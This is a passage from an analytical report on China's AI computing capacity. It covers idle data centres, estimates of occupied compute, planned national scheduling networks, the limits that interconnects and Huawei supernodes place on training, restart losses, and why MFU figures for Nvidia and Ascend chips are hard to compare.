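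Counting empty centres exaggerates the loss because the idle hardware is unusually weak. According to 赛格大道, more than half of China's 500 or so AI computing centres are empty. If 250 of the empty centres were small local ones with 100 PFLOPS each, their combined peak would be 25 EFLOPS, about 1 per cent of the national total for June 2026. Some empty centres are much larger, but the breakdown by chip brand also suggests a limited loss. In ChinaTalk's count, Chinese makers other than Huawei account for at most an eighth of the compute in China. If all their chips stood idle, the occupied share of computing power would fall by no more than 12 percentage points.

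Market shares allow a rough national estimate. Guo gives the three state telecoms companies 28 per cent of the market and public cloud companies 25 per cent. Other service providers and local state platforms make up the remaining 47 per cent, and Guo attributes most of the idle capacity to the weaker firms in this group. Suppose that market share reflects capacity, that the first two groups keep 80 per cent of their chips occupied and that the rest keep 30 per cent occupied:

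> 0.53 × 80% + 0.47 × 30% = 57%

If the occupancy rates are instead 60 and 20 per cent, the occupied share is 41 per cent. These rates are assumptions, but an occupied share of around one half fits the evidence better than either 30 or 71.4 per cent.

### Shortage and surplus in 2026

Demand grew after the first reports of a glut. Chinese users and companies processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026, according to official figures in *警惕算力泡沫*. AI agents probably contributed to the rise, because they generate many tokens per task. Compute use grew more slowly than the number of tokens, since newer models and software need less arithmetic per token, but a 1,400-fold increase in tokens still required far more chips.

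The best-equipped companies ran short of compute. Economic Daily reported in November 2026 that one leading model developer had stopped accepting new subscribers because it had nearly run out of computing capacity, and that the large internet companies' own clusters were fully loaded. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost no card in the company's cloud servers was idle. Wu had an interest in making demand look strong, but prices also suggest that it was. Guo writes that some advanced chips were worth 70 per cent of their original price after five years, whereas in early 2025 some sellers could not find buyers.

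National totals do not show this shortage. Guo cites an estimate that China would need 2,576.5 EFLOPS of advanced AI computing in 2026 and compares it with the 2,185 EFLOPS installed in June. By September the official total had reached 2,592, which would have closed the gap if all the capacity were interchangeable. But in November Economic Daily still described both shortage and idleness. Customers wanted fast chips with mature software and experienced operators, and much of the spare capacity had none of these. The newspaper describes one centre where utilization stayed low until engineers from the chip maker came to tune the system, then rose above 80 per cent.

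Demand has therefore probably absorbed most of the spare capacity in well-run clusters but not in the weaker local centres. Nobody can tell from the published data how much remains. The 36.8 per cent figure that Economic Daily quoted in November 2026 is for 2025, before much of the growth in demand and the installation of much of China's present stock.

### What a national computing network could recover

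The Chinese government plans to address the mismatch with a network through which customers anywhere in China could find and rent spare capacity. *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (Gong, 2025) describes MIIT's plan to make public computing power easier to use regardless of its provider or underlying technology. The plan called for common standards and identifiers by 2026. Reuters reported on a CAICT engineer's presentation that gave 2028 as the target for connecting public computing power nationwide.

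To fill an idle chip, such a network has to find the chip, confirm that it is free, match it with a suitable job, move the data there, run the program on whatever hardware the centre has, then measure the use and bill the customer. In a January 2026 study of the network's design, CAICT summarized the obstacles as compute that customers cannot find, cannot move work to and cannot use well. It described the existing networks as separate islands, some belonging to a region and others to an industry.

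Finding the capacity is the step that has progressed furthest. ITHome reports that the national database shows each centre's operating status and that the National Data Administration has access to it. Gao Wen said the database covered 70 per cent of China's compute, so its records could eventually show what share of compute is actually occupied across much of the country. *超六成算力纳入监测* (2026), a September article in the People's Daily Overseas Edition, gives the figure as "more than 60 per cent" in its headline, so it probably defines coverage differently.

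However, a platform cannot necessarily schedule all the compute it can see. Even if the 110 EFLOPS that the national platform could schedule had all been idle, and the platform had found work for every chip, the national occupied share would have risen by only about 7 percentage points. City platforms are also small. CAICT reports that Shanghai's platform offered about 18 EFLOPS in July 2025, some of it in Xinjiang and Hunan, while the city itself had 100 EFLOPS. Wuxi's platform combined 20 centres with about 3.6 EFLOPS in total and had served 17 companies.

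Regional figures suggest how much work the network would have to move. Guo compares each region's share of installed AI computing with market estimates of its share of demand:

| Region | Share of supply | Share of demand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% | −18.1 |
| Centre | 10.6% | 12% | −1.4 |
| West | 32.6% | 11% | +21.6 |
| North-east | 0.9% | 3% | −2.1 |

If total demand equalled total supply, the west would have a surplus of about 22 per cent of the country's capacity, or 470 EFLOPS in June 2026. That is more than four times what the national platform could schedule. Some eastern companies already run their own work in western data centres, so the actual surplus is probably smaller.

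The best candidates for transfer are jobs that fit in one centre and can wait, such as processing a large archive, adapting a small model or generating video. Real-time services are harder to move because transfer adds delay. Programs written for one make of chip may run badly on another, and Guo reports that efficiency falls sharply when a network combines different makes. Economic Daily adds that owners lack a trusted way to measure each other's computing and settle the bills. Connecting a hundred small centres also does not turn them into one large training cluster.

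Results from an existing network for scientific computing are somewhat encouraging. 环球网, a Chinese news site, reports that the National Supercomputing Internet supplied 10 billion core-hours in 2024 and increased utilization at its member centres by an average of 40 per cent. It is unclear from the report whether this increase is relative, which would take a centre from 30 per cent utilization to 42 per cent, or in percentage points, which would take it to 70 per cent. Core-hours usually measure the use of general-purpose processors, so the gain may not apply to AI chips.

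The network programme will also add capacity. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that the government expects 4 trillion yuan of direct investment between 2026 and 2030. A source told Reuters that China's state planning agency wants new projects to have a purchase agreement and a minimum level of use, to prevent another glut. Those conditions could raise the occupied share more than any scheduling platform, because they apply before anyone buys the chips.

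### The missing American and European figures

A comparable occupied share for the whole American or European fleet is hard to find. Guo contrasts China's 36.8 per cent with an expected vacancy rate of 1 per cent in North American data centres, where customers have leased 95 per cent of the capacity under construction. But vacancy measures unleased space, and a company can lease a whole building and leave its chips idle or wait months before installing any. The closest Chinese equivalent to the vacancy rate is the 28.6 per cent of racks that were empty in June 2026, though it is not the same measure.

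The available American figures do not show how much of the country's installed compute stands idle. Google's figure of over 95 per cent covers one company, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 75 to 85 per cent for AI servers also reflects interruptions within jobs. The 11 per cent that news outlets reported for xAI is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which does not measure how many chips are idle.

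Disclosure also differs between the two countries. Local governments paid for many of China's idle centres, and the central government has investigated the waste, so journalists could use procurement records and official criticism. Most AI chips in the United States belong to private companies, which have little reason to publish how many stand idle.

Discounting only China's compute for idle capacity can distort a comparison more than applying no discount at all. Customs records suggest that the United States has about seven times as much installed AI compute as China. If an analyst multiplies China's total by 0.3 and leaves the American total unchanged, the ratio rises to 23 to 1. If the occupied share is 0.5 in China and 0.8 in the United States, the ratio is about 11 to 1, and if the shares are equal, it stays at 7 to 1.

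## How interconnects limit what a country's chips can do together

Even if every idle chip in China were in use, the chips would still be spread over hundreds of separate centres. One hundred clusters of 1,000 chips have the same combined peak speed as one cluster of 100,000 and can answer about as many user requests, but they cannot train one large model as quickly. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of hardware faults in training, describes 54 days of Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s. One cluster of 1,000 H100s would need almost two and a half years to do the same work. Sixteen such clusters could share the work only if the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips, were fast enough.

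### A training step

Chips that train a model together repeat the same cycle many thousands of times. In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the training data. Each group computes gradients, the corrections to the model's parameters that would reduce its errors on that data. The groups then average their gradients so that every copy changes in the same way. A group that finishes early must wait, because the next cycle cannot start until every group has the average.

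Suppose 1,024 H100s, in 128 servers of eight, train a model with 70 billion parameters on 4 million tokens per step. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so at an MFU of 40 per cent:

> computing time = (6 × 70 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^6) ÷ (1,024 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40) = 4.15 seconds

At two bytes each, the gradients take up 140 GB. If the eight chips in a server share one copy of the model, each chip has 17.5 GB to average with its counterparts in the other servers. A common method is the ring all-reduce, in which chips pass pieces of the data around a ring, once to add them up and once to distribute the totals. Each chip therefore sends about twice its 17.5 GB, or 35 GB, however many servers are in the ring. If the chips do not compute while they exchange data, the speed of the links has a large effect:

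| Link speed per chip | Exchange | Whole step | Share of ideal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB/s | 0.7 s | 4.85 s | 86% |
| 1.25 GB/s | 28 s | 32.15 s | 13% |

The faster link is typical of AI clusters, and the slower one is an ordinary 10-gigabit connection. MFU measured over the whole step would be 34 per cent with the faster links and 5 per cent with the slower ones.

Software can overlap part of the exchange with computation by sending the gradients for some layers of the model while the chips are still computing others. With perfect overlap, the fast network would add no time. The slow one would still hold the cluster to 15 per cent of its ideal speed, because sending takes 28 seconds and computing takes only 4.15. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of overlap on 256 Huawei Ascend chips that were training a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters. With a standard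 communication library, overlap shortened each step by 26 per cent, but the transfers slowed the computation running alongside them by 25 per cent.

Adding chips increases the share of time spent waiting unless each step also processes more tokens. With ten times as many chips and the same 4 million tokens, computing takes about 0.4 seconds but each chip still sends 35 GB, so even the fast network gives only 37 per cent of the ideal speed. Developers can process more tokens per step, but beyond a certain point the extra data hardly improves the correction. In the research that Hu and colleagues cite, communication takes 30 to 45 per cent of training time. That is well above the 14 per cent in the example, partly because chips training very large models also exchange data in the middle of a step.

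### Links inside a rack and between racks

A model too large for one chip must be divided among several, which then have to exchange data. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), most of whose authors work at Huawei, explains how the method of dividing a model determines the network it needs. Pipeline parallelism, which gives each group of chips different layers, and data parallelism both send fairly little data between servers. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within a layer, and expert parallelism places the parts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Both need frequent, small and very fast exchanges, so many operators confine these two methods to a single server.

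Large clusters therefore have a very fast network within each server or rack and a slower one between racks. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 extends the fast network to 72 chips in one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is a "supernode", a larger system in which 384 Ascend 910C chips across twelve racks share one fast network. Four more racks hold the switches that connect them. The table's specifications come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and its per-chip figures are those specifications divided by the number of chips.

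| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 |
| 16-bit peak (PFLOP/s) | 180 | 300 |
| 16-bit peak per chip (PFLOP/s) | 2.5 | 0.78 |
| Memory (TB) | 13.8 | 49.2 |
| Memory speed (TB/s) | 576 | 1,229 |
| Link speed per chip, inside the system (GB/s) | 900 | 350 |
| Link speed per chip, to other systems (GB/s) | 50 | 50 |
| Power (kW) | 145 | 559 |

Nvidia's links are 18 times as fast inside the system as outside it, and Huawei's are seven times as fast. Extending the fast internal network to more chips reduces traffic on the slower external one. If 64 chips shared each copy of the 70-billion-parameter model instead of eight, each chip would have 2.2 GB to average with other groups, and the exchange at 50 GB/s would take less than 0.1 seconds instead of 0.7.

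In *HyperParallel-FSDP*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 505 billion parameters on one 384-chip supernode. Sharing parameters and gradients among the chips took 2.9 per cent of each step. This figure excludes some traffic, such as the exchanges between experts. Because training used only one supernode, it also did not involve the links between supernodes, which Sun and colleagues describe as roughly ten times slower.

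### More chips in place of better ones

Each Ascend 910C has about a third of the arithmetic speed of a chip in Nvidia's rack, so Huawei connects five times as many. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, conclude that the number of chips more than makes up for their lower speed. The link speeds support this conclusion. A slower chip takes longer to compute its share of the work, so it needs less link speed. Relative to its arithmetic speed, the Ascend has about a quarter more link speed inside the system than Nvidia's chip and three times as much outside it.

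Tests of the network are also favourable to Huawei, though less so than its own early figures. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers in the supernode is less than 3 per cent below bandwidth within a server. Hu and colleagues, some of whom also work at Huawei, measured 170 GB/s within a server and 150 GB/s between servers, a drop of 12 per cent. Conventional cluster networks typically deliver only tens of GB/s.

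The approach needs a lot of power and equipment. Copper links between chips lose too much signal beyond about a metre, according to 陶 (2026) in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, so a system that spans many racks needs optical fibre. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical transceivers, the devices that convert electrical signals to light and back, in each CloudMatrix, or 18 per chip. In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system with 256 H100s but never produced it, because the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Moving data also takes up part of the Ascend chip. Hu and colleagues found that the chip reached 95 per cent of its peak link speed only when half of its vector cores, which handle the simpler arithmetic, were transferring data.

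Huawei has built supernodes in large numbers, though they do not relieve China's shortage of chips and high-bandwidth memory. The company said in September that customers had more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has all 384 chips, their combined peak is at least 300 EFLOPS, about 12 per cent of China's official total for that month. A newer supernode, based on the Ascend 950, can connect up to 8,192 chips, and Huawei displayed one with 1,024 in the summer of 2026. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei began renting Ascend 950 clusters to customers abroad on 30 November.

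The next version is planned to connect 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, which are due in 2027. Their combined 8-bit peak would be up to 8 EFLOPS, equal to about 4,000 H100s, so each chip would roughly match the peak of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Huawei says that 5,500 new optical units will replace 40,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, about as much power as a CloudMatrix 384 uses.

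### Failures and restarts

When thousands of chips work in step, one failure can stop them all. The Llama 3 run was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. 陶 treats these interruptions as evidence that conventional networks between servers have reached their limit, but Meta's later data point to other causes. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) analysed a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips. Faults in the chips' high-bandwidth memory caused 23 per cent of interruptions, while network switches and cables caused only 5 per cent. The job still spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on productive training.

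Some faults do not stop the job, such as silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong results without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* notes that Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to this problem, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. On Meta's 32,000-chip job, engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers, and some investigations took days.

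Restarts take time because the software has to notice the failure, find a replacement, reconnect the chips and load the last checkpoint. According to *FFTrainer* (2025), Nvidia's communication library waits ten minutes by default before it treats a chip that has stopped responding as failed. Reconnecting also takes longer in a larger cluster. With Meta's own version of the library, it took 17 seconds for 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds for 98,000. Leaving aside the work lost since the last checkpoint:

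> productive-time share ≈ 1 − (minutes lost per failure ÷ minutes between failures)

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 chips fails every 18 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart, so it is productive 44 per cent of the time. Their solution divides the cluster into groups of several thousand chips, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others go on training. This cut the delay to 3 minutes and raised productive time to 80 per cent. The effect on the quality of the finished model is less certain, since they tested it with 256 chips and extrapolated.

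The 44 per cent figure may be too low. Meta recorded 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on the 32,000-chip job. At that rate, a 100,000-chip job with eight chips per server would have one failure every 50 minutes. If each restart took 10 minutes, 80 per cent of the time would be productive even without the new method. Estimates of the productive-time share for the very largest jobs therefore differ by a factor of almost two.

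At smaller scales, Chinese developers have matched Meta's results. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports productive time of up to 97 per cent on a three-month job with 9,600 GPUs. That result may not carry over to Ascend clusters, which need more chips for the same work. A job that fits on 30,000 of Nvidia's B200s would need about 100,000 Ascend 910Cs. If the Ascends failed and restarted as Meta's chips do, productive time would fall from about 95 per cent to between 44 and 80 per cent.

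### Mixed chips and Colossus 1

A cluster also loses time when its chips run at different speeds. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the faster ones sit idle until the slowest finish. News reports used this effect to explain why SpaceX, xAI's owner, leased the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to a competitor, Anthropic, in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites an analysis by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, which counted about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s at the site. It gives xAI's utilization as 11 per cent, compared with 40 per cent or more at Meta and Google.

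The mix of chips can explain only a small part of that difference. With each GB200 counted as 2.5 H100e, the whole cluster has a peak of 250,000 H100e. If every chip ran at the speed of an H100, the cluster would deliver 220,000 H100e, a loss of 12 per cent. That would lower an MFU of 40 per cent to about 35 per cent, still well above 11 per cent. Engineers can reduce this loss by giving the faster chips more data.

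凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026) recounts a second problem described by Bloomberg's sources. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models across three campuses but ran into delays connecting Colossus 1 to the other two, more than 10 miles away, and ageing network equipment made the delays worse. Old links with too little capacity are a more plausible cause than distance, which is unlikely to have been the obstacle because light crosses 10 miles of fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond. SpaceX decided that renting out the site was worth more than fixing it. Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month.

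The lease is weak evidence that Colossus 1 could not train models. Mirae Asset's analysts also reported that xAI had moved its core training to Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 1 had been doing some of it. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) describes SpaceX's stock-market filing, which shows that the agreement also covers capacity at Colossus 2, even though that site has newer and more uniform chips. The filing presents the deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity, so xAI may have had more compute than it needed.

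Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 mainly to serve its customers. Mixed hardware matters much less for inference than for training, because a server with H100s can work on its own requests without waiting for one with GB200s. A national total should therefore count Colossus 1 in full for inference, but an estimate of the largest possible training run should not simply add its chips to those of Colossus 2.

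### Training across 300 kilometres

Chinese telecoms companies have reported training large models across separate data centres with little loss of efficiency, which seems to make the location of chips unimportant. CAICT describes a trial in which China Unicom's Lingang centre in Shanghai trained a large model across 300 kilometres at more than 95 per cent of the efficiency of a single cluster. The connection between sites had less than one-sixteenth of the capacity of the network inside them. In another trial, China Mobile used 800-gigabit Ethernet links to train a 70-billion-parameter model across data centres and reported more than 98 per cent efficiency.

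The earlier example suggests that these figures are plausible. Suppose the 1,024 H100s are split equally between two sites 300 kilometres apart. Each site adds up its own gradients and sends the 140 GB total to the other. The 512 chips at a site have a combined link speed of 25,600 GB/s, and one-sixteenth of that is 1,600 GB/s, so:

> 140 GB ÷ 1,600 GB/s = 0.09 seconds

The step then takes 4.94 seconds instead of 4.85, and the cluster keeps 98 per cent of its speed. Light takes about 1.5 milliseconds to travel 300 kilometres through fibre, which adds almost nothing to a step of several seconds.

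The capacity of the link matters far more than its length. In this example, carrying 1,600 GB/s would take sixteen 800-gigabit connections. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as many chips, would need 160 connections to keep the loss equally small.

The trials are also less impressive than their percentages make them look. CAICT does not report how many chips either trial used, or the distance in China Mobile's trial. With only 64 H100s, a step of the same size would take more than a minute, so even a slow link would cause little delay. The percentages also compare the split cluster with a single cluster of the same kind, so a high percentage is compatible with a poor MFU if the single cluster's MFU was also poor. Neither trial shows that tens of thousands of chips could train together for months over such a distance.

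The best evidence for training at that scale comes from clusters on neighbouring sites. Salpekar and colleagues explain that a cluster of more than 100,000 chips must span several buildings. At Meta, delays between chips in different buildings are 30 times as long as within a rack, and the network between buildings has less capacity than the networks inside them. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model in one building and sends only gradients between buildings.

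Joining a hundred small centres would be much harder than joining two large ones. Suppose each has 1,024 H100s and a connection of 100 gigabits per second, or 12.5 GB/s. Connected in a ring, each site would have to send about 280 GB per step, which would take 22 seconds and reduce the combined cluster to 18 per cent of its ideal speed. Together, the sites would also process 400 million tokens per step, probably far more than the model could learn from efficiently. If they exchanged corrections only once every hundred steps, they would spend 4 per cent of their time waiting, but their copies of the model would drift apart between exchanges and might learn less from the same data.

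### Work that scattered chips can do

Inference is the largest task that does not need a giant cluster, because separate copies of a model can answer different users without exchanging data. Each copy still needs fast links between its own chips. Hu and colleagues cite estimates that communication takes 10 to 40 per cent of the time when a large model runs on many chips. According to Zuo and colleagues, DeepSeek used groups of 32 H800s (a version of the H100 with slower links) to read users' prompts and groups of 144 to write the answers. A small local centre with the computing power of 100 H100s could not hold a group of 144. It could run the same model on fewer chips, but each chip would probably produce less.

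Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is also easy to split across sites. Most of the computation can go into generating these attempts, called "rollouts", and each site can do this with its own copy of the model. The site sends back text, which takes up little space, and periodically receives updated parameters. For a 70-billion-parameter model, each update is 140 GB and takes 11 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit connection. If updates arrive every ten minutes, transfers take less than 2 per cent of the time, and the site can keep working with the old parameters while it waits.

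Scattered chips are also suitable for producing synthetic training data, testing finished models and running small experiments. A developer with one large cluster and many small ones can do this work on the small ones and reserve the large cluster for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

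## How software decides what each chip delivers

A chip that has power, a job to run and a fast network still does far less arithmetic than it is rated for. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the last factor in the calculation, accounts for this shortfall, much of which depends on software. Programs set the order in which a chip fetches data, calculates and exchanges results, and a poor order leaves its processors idle. Reported MFU for large-model training ranges from about 10 to 50 per cent, but the figures are often based on different definitions.

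### Calculating MFU

Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. The chip does one multiplication and one addition when the model processes the token, then about four more operations when it works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

> MFU = tokens per second × 6 × active parameters ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

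The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection, supplies all the inputs. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Reflection pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, an average of 12.6 million tokens per second. It used 6,144 Nvidia B300 processors, each with a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s):

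> (12.6 × 10^6 × 6 × 23.4 × 10^9) ÷ (6,144 × 2,250 × 10^12) = 12.8%

Reflection's own headline figure is 21 per cent of peak, which applies when the job is running steadily. The average over all the steps was 18 per cent, because the job ran slowly after each of its 103 restarts and typically took 34 minutes to regain 90 per cent of its normal speed. The run also made lasting progress during only 77 per cent of the calendar time, which brings the average over the whole period down to 13.9 per cent. Rounding and small differences in how Reflection counts parameters and tokens could explain the difference from 12.8 per cent.

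An analyst estimating usable compute can combine the 18 per cent with a productive-time share of 77 per cent, or use the 12.8 per cent alone, which already includes the failures. The 77 per cent counts 1.7 of the 21.9 days as unproductive, although Reflection was using the cluster for other purposes during that time. Excluding those days raises the productive-time share to about 83 per cent.

### Why two MFU figures may not be comparable

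The length of the measurement matters as much as the treatment of restarts. Sun and colleagues trained a 505-billion-parameter model on a Huawei supernode and report an MFU of 19.1 per cent, measured over 21 steps that took less than three minutes in total, while Beam's 18 per cent is an average over three weeks.

The choice of peak can also change the result by several percentage points. An Ascend 910C has two processor dies, and Sun and colleagues' figures imply a peak of about 353 TFLOP/s for each, or 706 for the chip. The specifications of a complete CloudMatrix 384 imply about 780 per chip. Using the higher peak lowers the best result in their paper from 48.0 to 43.4 per cent for the same work by the chips.

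Developers also disagree about how to count attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with earlier ones. The formula above leaves it out. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, attention made up only about 2 per cent of the arithmetic in pre-training, but its share grows with the length of the text. When Reflection later trained Beam on longer texts, MFU was 13.7 per cent at 32,000 tokens and 7.7 per cent at 512,000. Part of that drop is probably due to the attention arithmetic that the formula leaves out.

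Other developers include attention in the count, but a model that processes text from left to right uses only half of the possible pairs of tokens. Sun and colleagues count that half. Counting every pair would double the attention term. If attention made up a fifth of the work with half the pairs counted, counting them all would raise an MFU of 40 per cent to 48 per cent.

Recomputation creates a gap in the other direction. When a chip lacks the memory to store all the intermediate results of a training step, the software discards some and recalculates them later. Recomputing everything raises the work from six operations per parameter to eight, but MFU excludes the extra two because they add nothing to the training. Sun and colleagues recomputed 47 of their model's 51 layers, so their MFU of 19.1 per cent probably means the chips were running at about 25 per cent of peak. Beam's pre-training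 needed no recomputation.

The type of model makes the largest difference. *ForgeTrain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, reached 48.5 per cent on H100s with a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and 23.5 per cent with a mixture-of-experts model. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few "experts", often on other chips, and each expert gets a smaller and less predictable amount of work. On the Huawei supernode, sending tokens to experts took 19.5 per cent of each step.

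Most training clusters fall short of CAICT's yardstick of 40 to 50 per cent, but that yardstick suits dense models. Most published mixture-of-experts results are between 19 and 30 per cent, whichever country made the chips.

### How a weaker chip can score higher

MFU is a percentage of a chip's own peak, so a slow chip can reach a high figure more easily. Suppose each step of a job needs 500 trillion operations and half a second of waiting for data. A chip with a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s calculates for half a second and waits for half a second, so its MFU is 50 per cent. A chip with a peak of 300 TFLOP/s calculates for 1.67 seconds and also waits for half a second. Its MFU is 77 per cent, but the step takes more than twice as long.

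*AsyncHZP* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at ByteDance trained a dense model with 36 billion parameters at an MFU of 49.5 per cent on an unnamed accelerator. The accelerator's peak is a little over 300 TFLOP/s, so each chip delivered about 150 TFLOP/s. An H100 would deliver the same at an MFU of 15 per cent.

To compare chips, an analyst has to multiply each MFU figure by the peak throughput used to calculate it. The table does this for several training runs, including the one in Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). The paper simulates the Ascend 910B, whose peak varies from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s.

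| Source | Chip | Model | MFU | TFLOP/s delivered per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Nvidia H100 | Dense, 1 billion | 48.5% | 480 |
| Sun and colleagues | Ascend 910C | Dense, 7 billion | 48.0% | 339 |
| Bai and colleagues | Unnamed | Dense, 36 billion | 49.5% | about 150 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Nvidia B300 | Experts, 501 billion | 21% | 473 |
| He and colleagues | Nvidia H100 | Experts, 16 billion | 23.5% | 232 |
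| Sun and colleagues | Ascend 910C | Experts, 505 billion | 19.1% | 135 |
| *Pangu Ultra MoE* | Ascend 910B | Experts, 718 billion | 30.0% | 84 to 120 |

The three dense models have almost the same MFU, but the H100 delivers more than three times as much compute as ByteDance's chip. Among the mixture-of-experts models, Pangu has the highest MFU but one of the lowest outputs per chip. Beam and the 505-billion-parameter model on Ascend are similar in size and MFU, yet each B300 did about 3.5 times as much work as each 910C, mostly because of the hardware.

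### CUDA and CANN

A software stack turns a description of a model into instructions for a particular chip. Developers usually write the model in a framework such as PyTorch, as a series of operations on large arrays of numbers. The framework passes each operation to a library, which selects a kernel, a small program written for that type of chip. A compiler may merge several operations into one kernel, so the chip does not have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. A communication library exchanges data with other chips, and a runtime and driver send the work to the hardware.

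One badly chosen kernel can slow down a whole cluster. Reflection found that a kernel for normalization, a minor step that rescales numbers, took up so many of the B300's processing units that none were left for the communication kernels. Replacing it with another kernel from Nvidia shortened each training step by 10 per cent.

Nvidia's stack is called CUDA and Huawei's is called CANN. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MindVL*, a paper by Huawei engineers, match their main parts:

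| Task | CUDA | CANN |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizing a whole model | TensorRT | Graph Engine |
| Ready-made operations | cuDNN | aclNN |
| Templates for new kernels | CUTLASS | Ascend C, high-level |
| Writing kernels from scratch | CUDA C | Ascend C, low-level |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |

CANN has a counterpart for every part of CUDA, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it covers fewer of the less common operations and has fewer outside tools and a smaller community. Programs written for CUDA, including Megatron-LM and the FlashAttention kernels, do not run unmodified on Ascend chips, so Huawei maintains an adaptation of Megatron-LM called MindSpeed. Some operations that CANN does support run slowly. Chen and colleagues found that CANN 8.0 handled convolutions, which are common in image models, so inefficiently that they rewrote them as matrix multiplications.

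Software tuning can make the same hardware much faster. CAICT describes an Ascend supernode in Guangdong on which China Telecom's engineers merged operations, improved communication and separated prompt processing from answer generation. These changes raised the output per chip of a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by a factor of 2.5 to 4.3. A customer without such engineers would have got less than half as much output from the same chips.

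### A field study of 16 Ascend chips

Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes how this affects an ordinary user. Yu, a data scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, set up two inference services on one machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. Both used versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model. In the first, the model graded tens of thousands of answers from each of twenty other language models. In the second, a version that can also process images took standard tests of visual reasoning.

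The services ran on vLLM-Ascend, an adaptation of the popular inference program vLLM. Yu had to make twelve changes to its source code before both services worked. Some faults stopped the program immediately, while others appeared only when the first real request arrived, because the start-up test used different code. The most dangerous fault occurred when Yu split the model between two groups of chips. The software wrongly merged several streams of intermediate results at the boundary, and the model kept producing corrupted output without any error message.

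Yu sorts the problems into eight classes:

| Class of limitation | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing features | The program did not reserve the memory that the image model needed |
| Splitting a model across chips | At most eight chips could share the work of one layer |
| Device faults | Chips stopped under sustained load with memory-address errors |
| Compilation | The image model had to run its operations one at a time |
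| Advanced features | Drafting tokens ahead of time, which speeds up answers, was unstable |
| Throughput | Total output peaked at about four streams of requests and then fell |
| Diagnostics | Error codes seldom revealed the cause of a failure |
| Fragmentation | Each update could break a working combination of versions, settings and patches |

Several of the fixes reduced speed. For the image model, Yu switched off a method of dividing long inputs among the chips and a faster way of sending tokens to experts, because both conflicted with image inputs. The safest settings for the grading service also left out drafting. Yu could not fix the device faults because they came from inside Huawei's compiled kernels, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when it failed.

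The study cannot show how much slower Ascend is than Nvidia, because Yu did not run the same services on Nvidia chips. It covers one machine and one series of vLLM-Ascend releases, and Yu expects later releases to fix several of the faults. The models were also hard to run because they used new kinds of attention that the software had barely begun to support. Yu calls the speed measurements coarse observations. Yu attributes the limit of four streams to the software stack, but the study has no comparison that could rule out the model or the settings as partial causes.

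Both services eventually worked. The image model scored 57.8 per cent on one visual test and 48.0 per cent on a harder version, matching or beating the reference software. Yu concludes that the main cost of using the chips is engineering time rather than their purchase price. A large developer can spread that cost over thousands of chips, but a small data centre has only a few dozen. This helps explain why experienced operators keep Ascend clusters busy while some local centres stand idle.

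### Large models trained on Ascend

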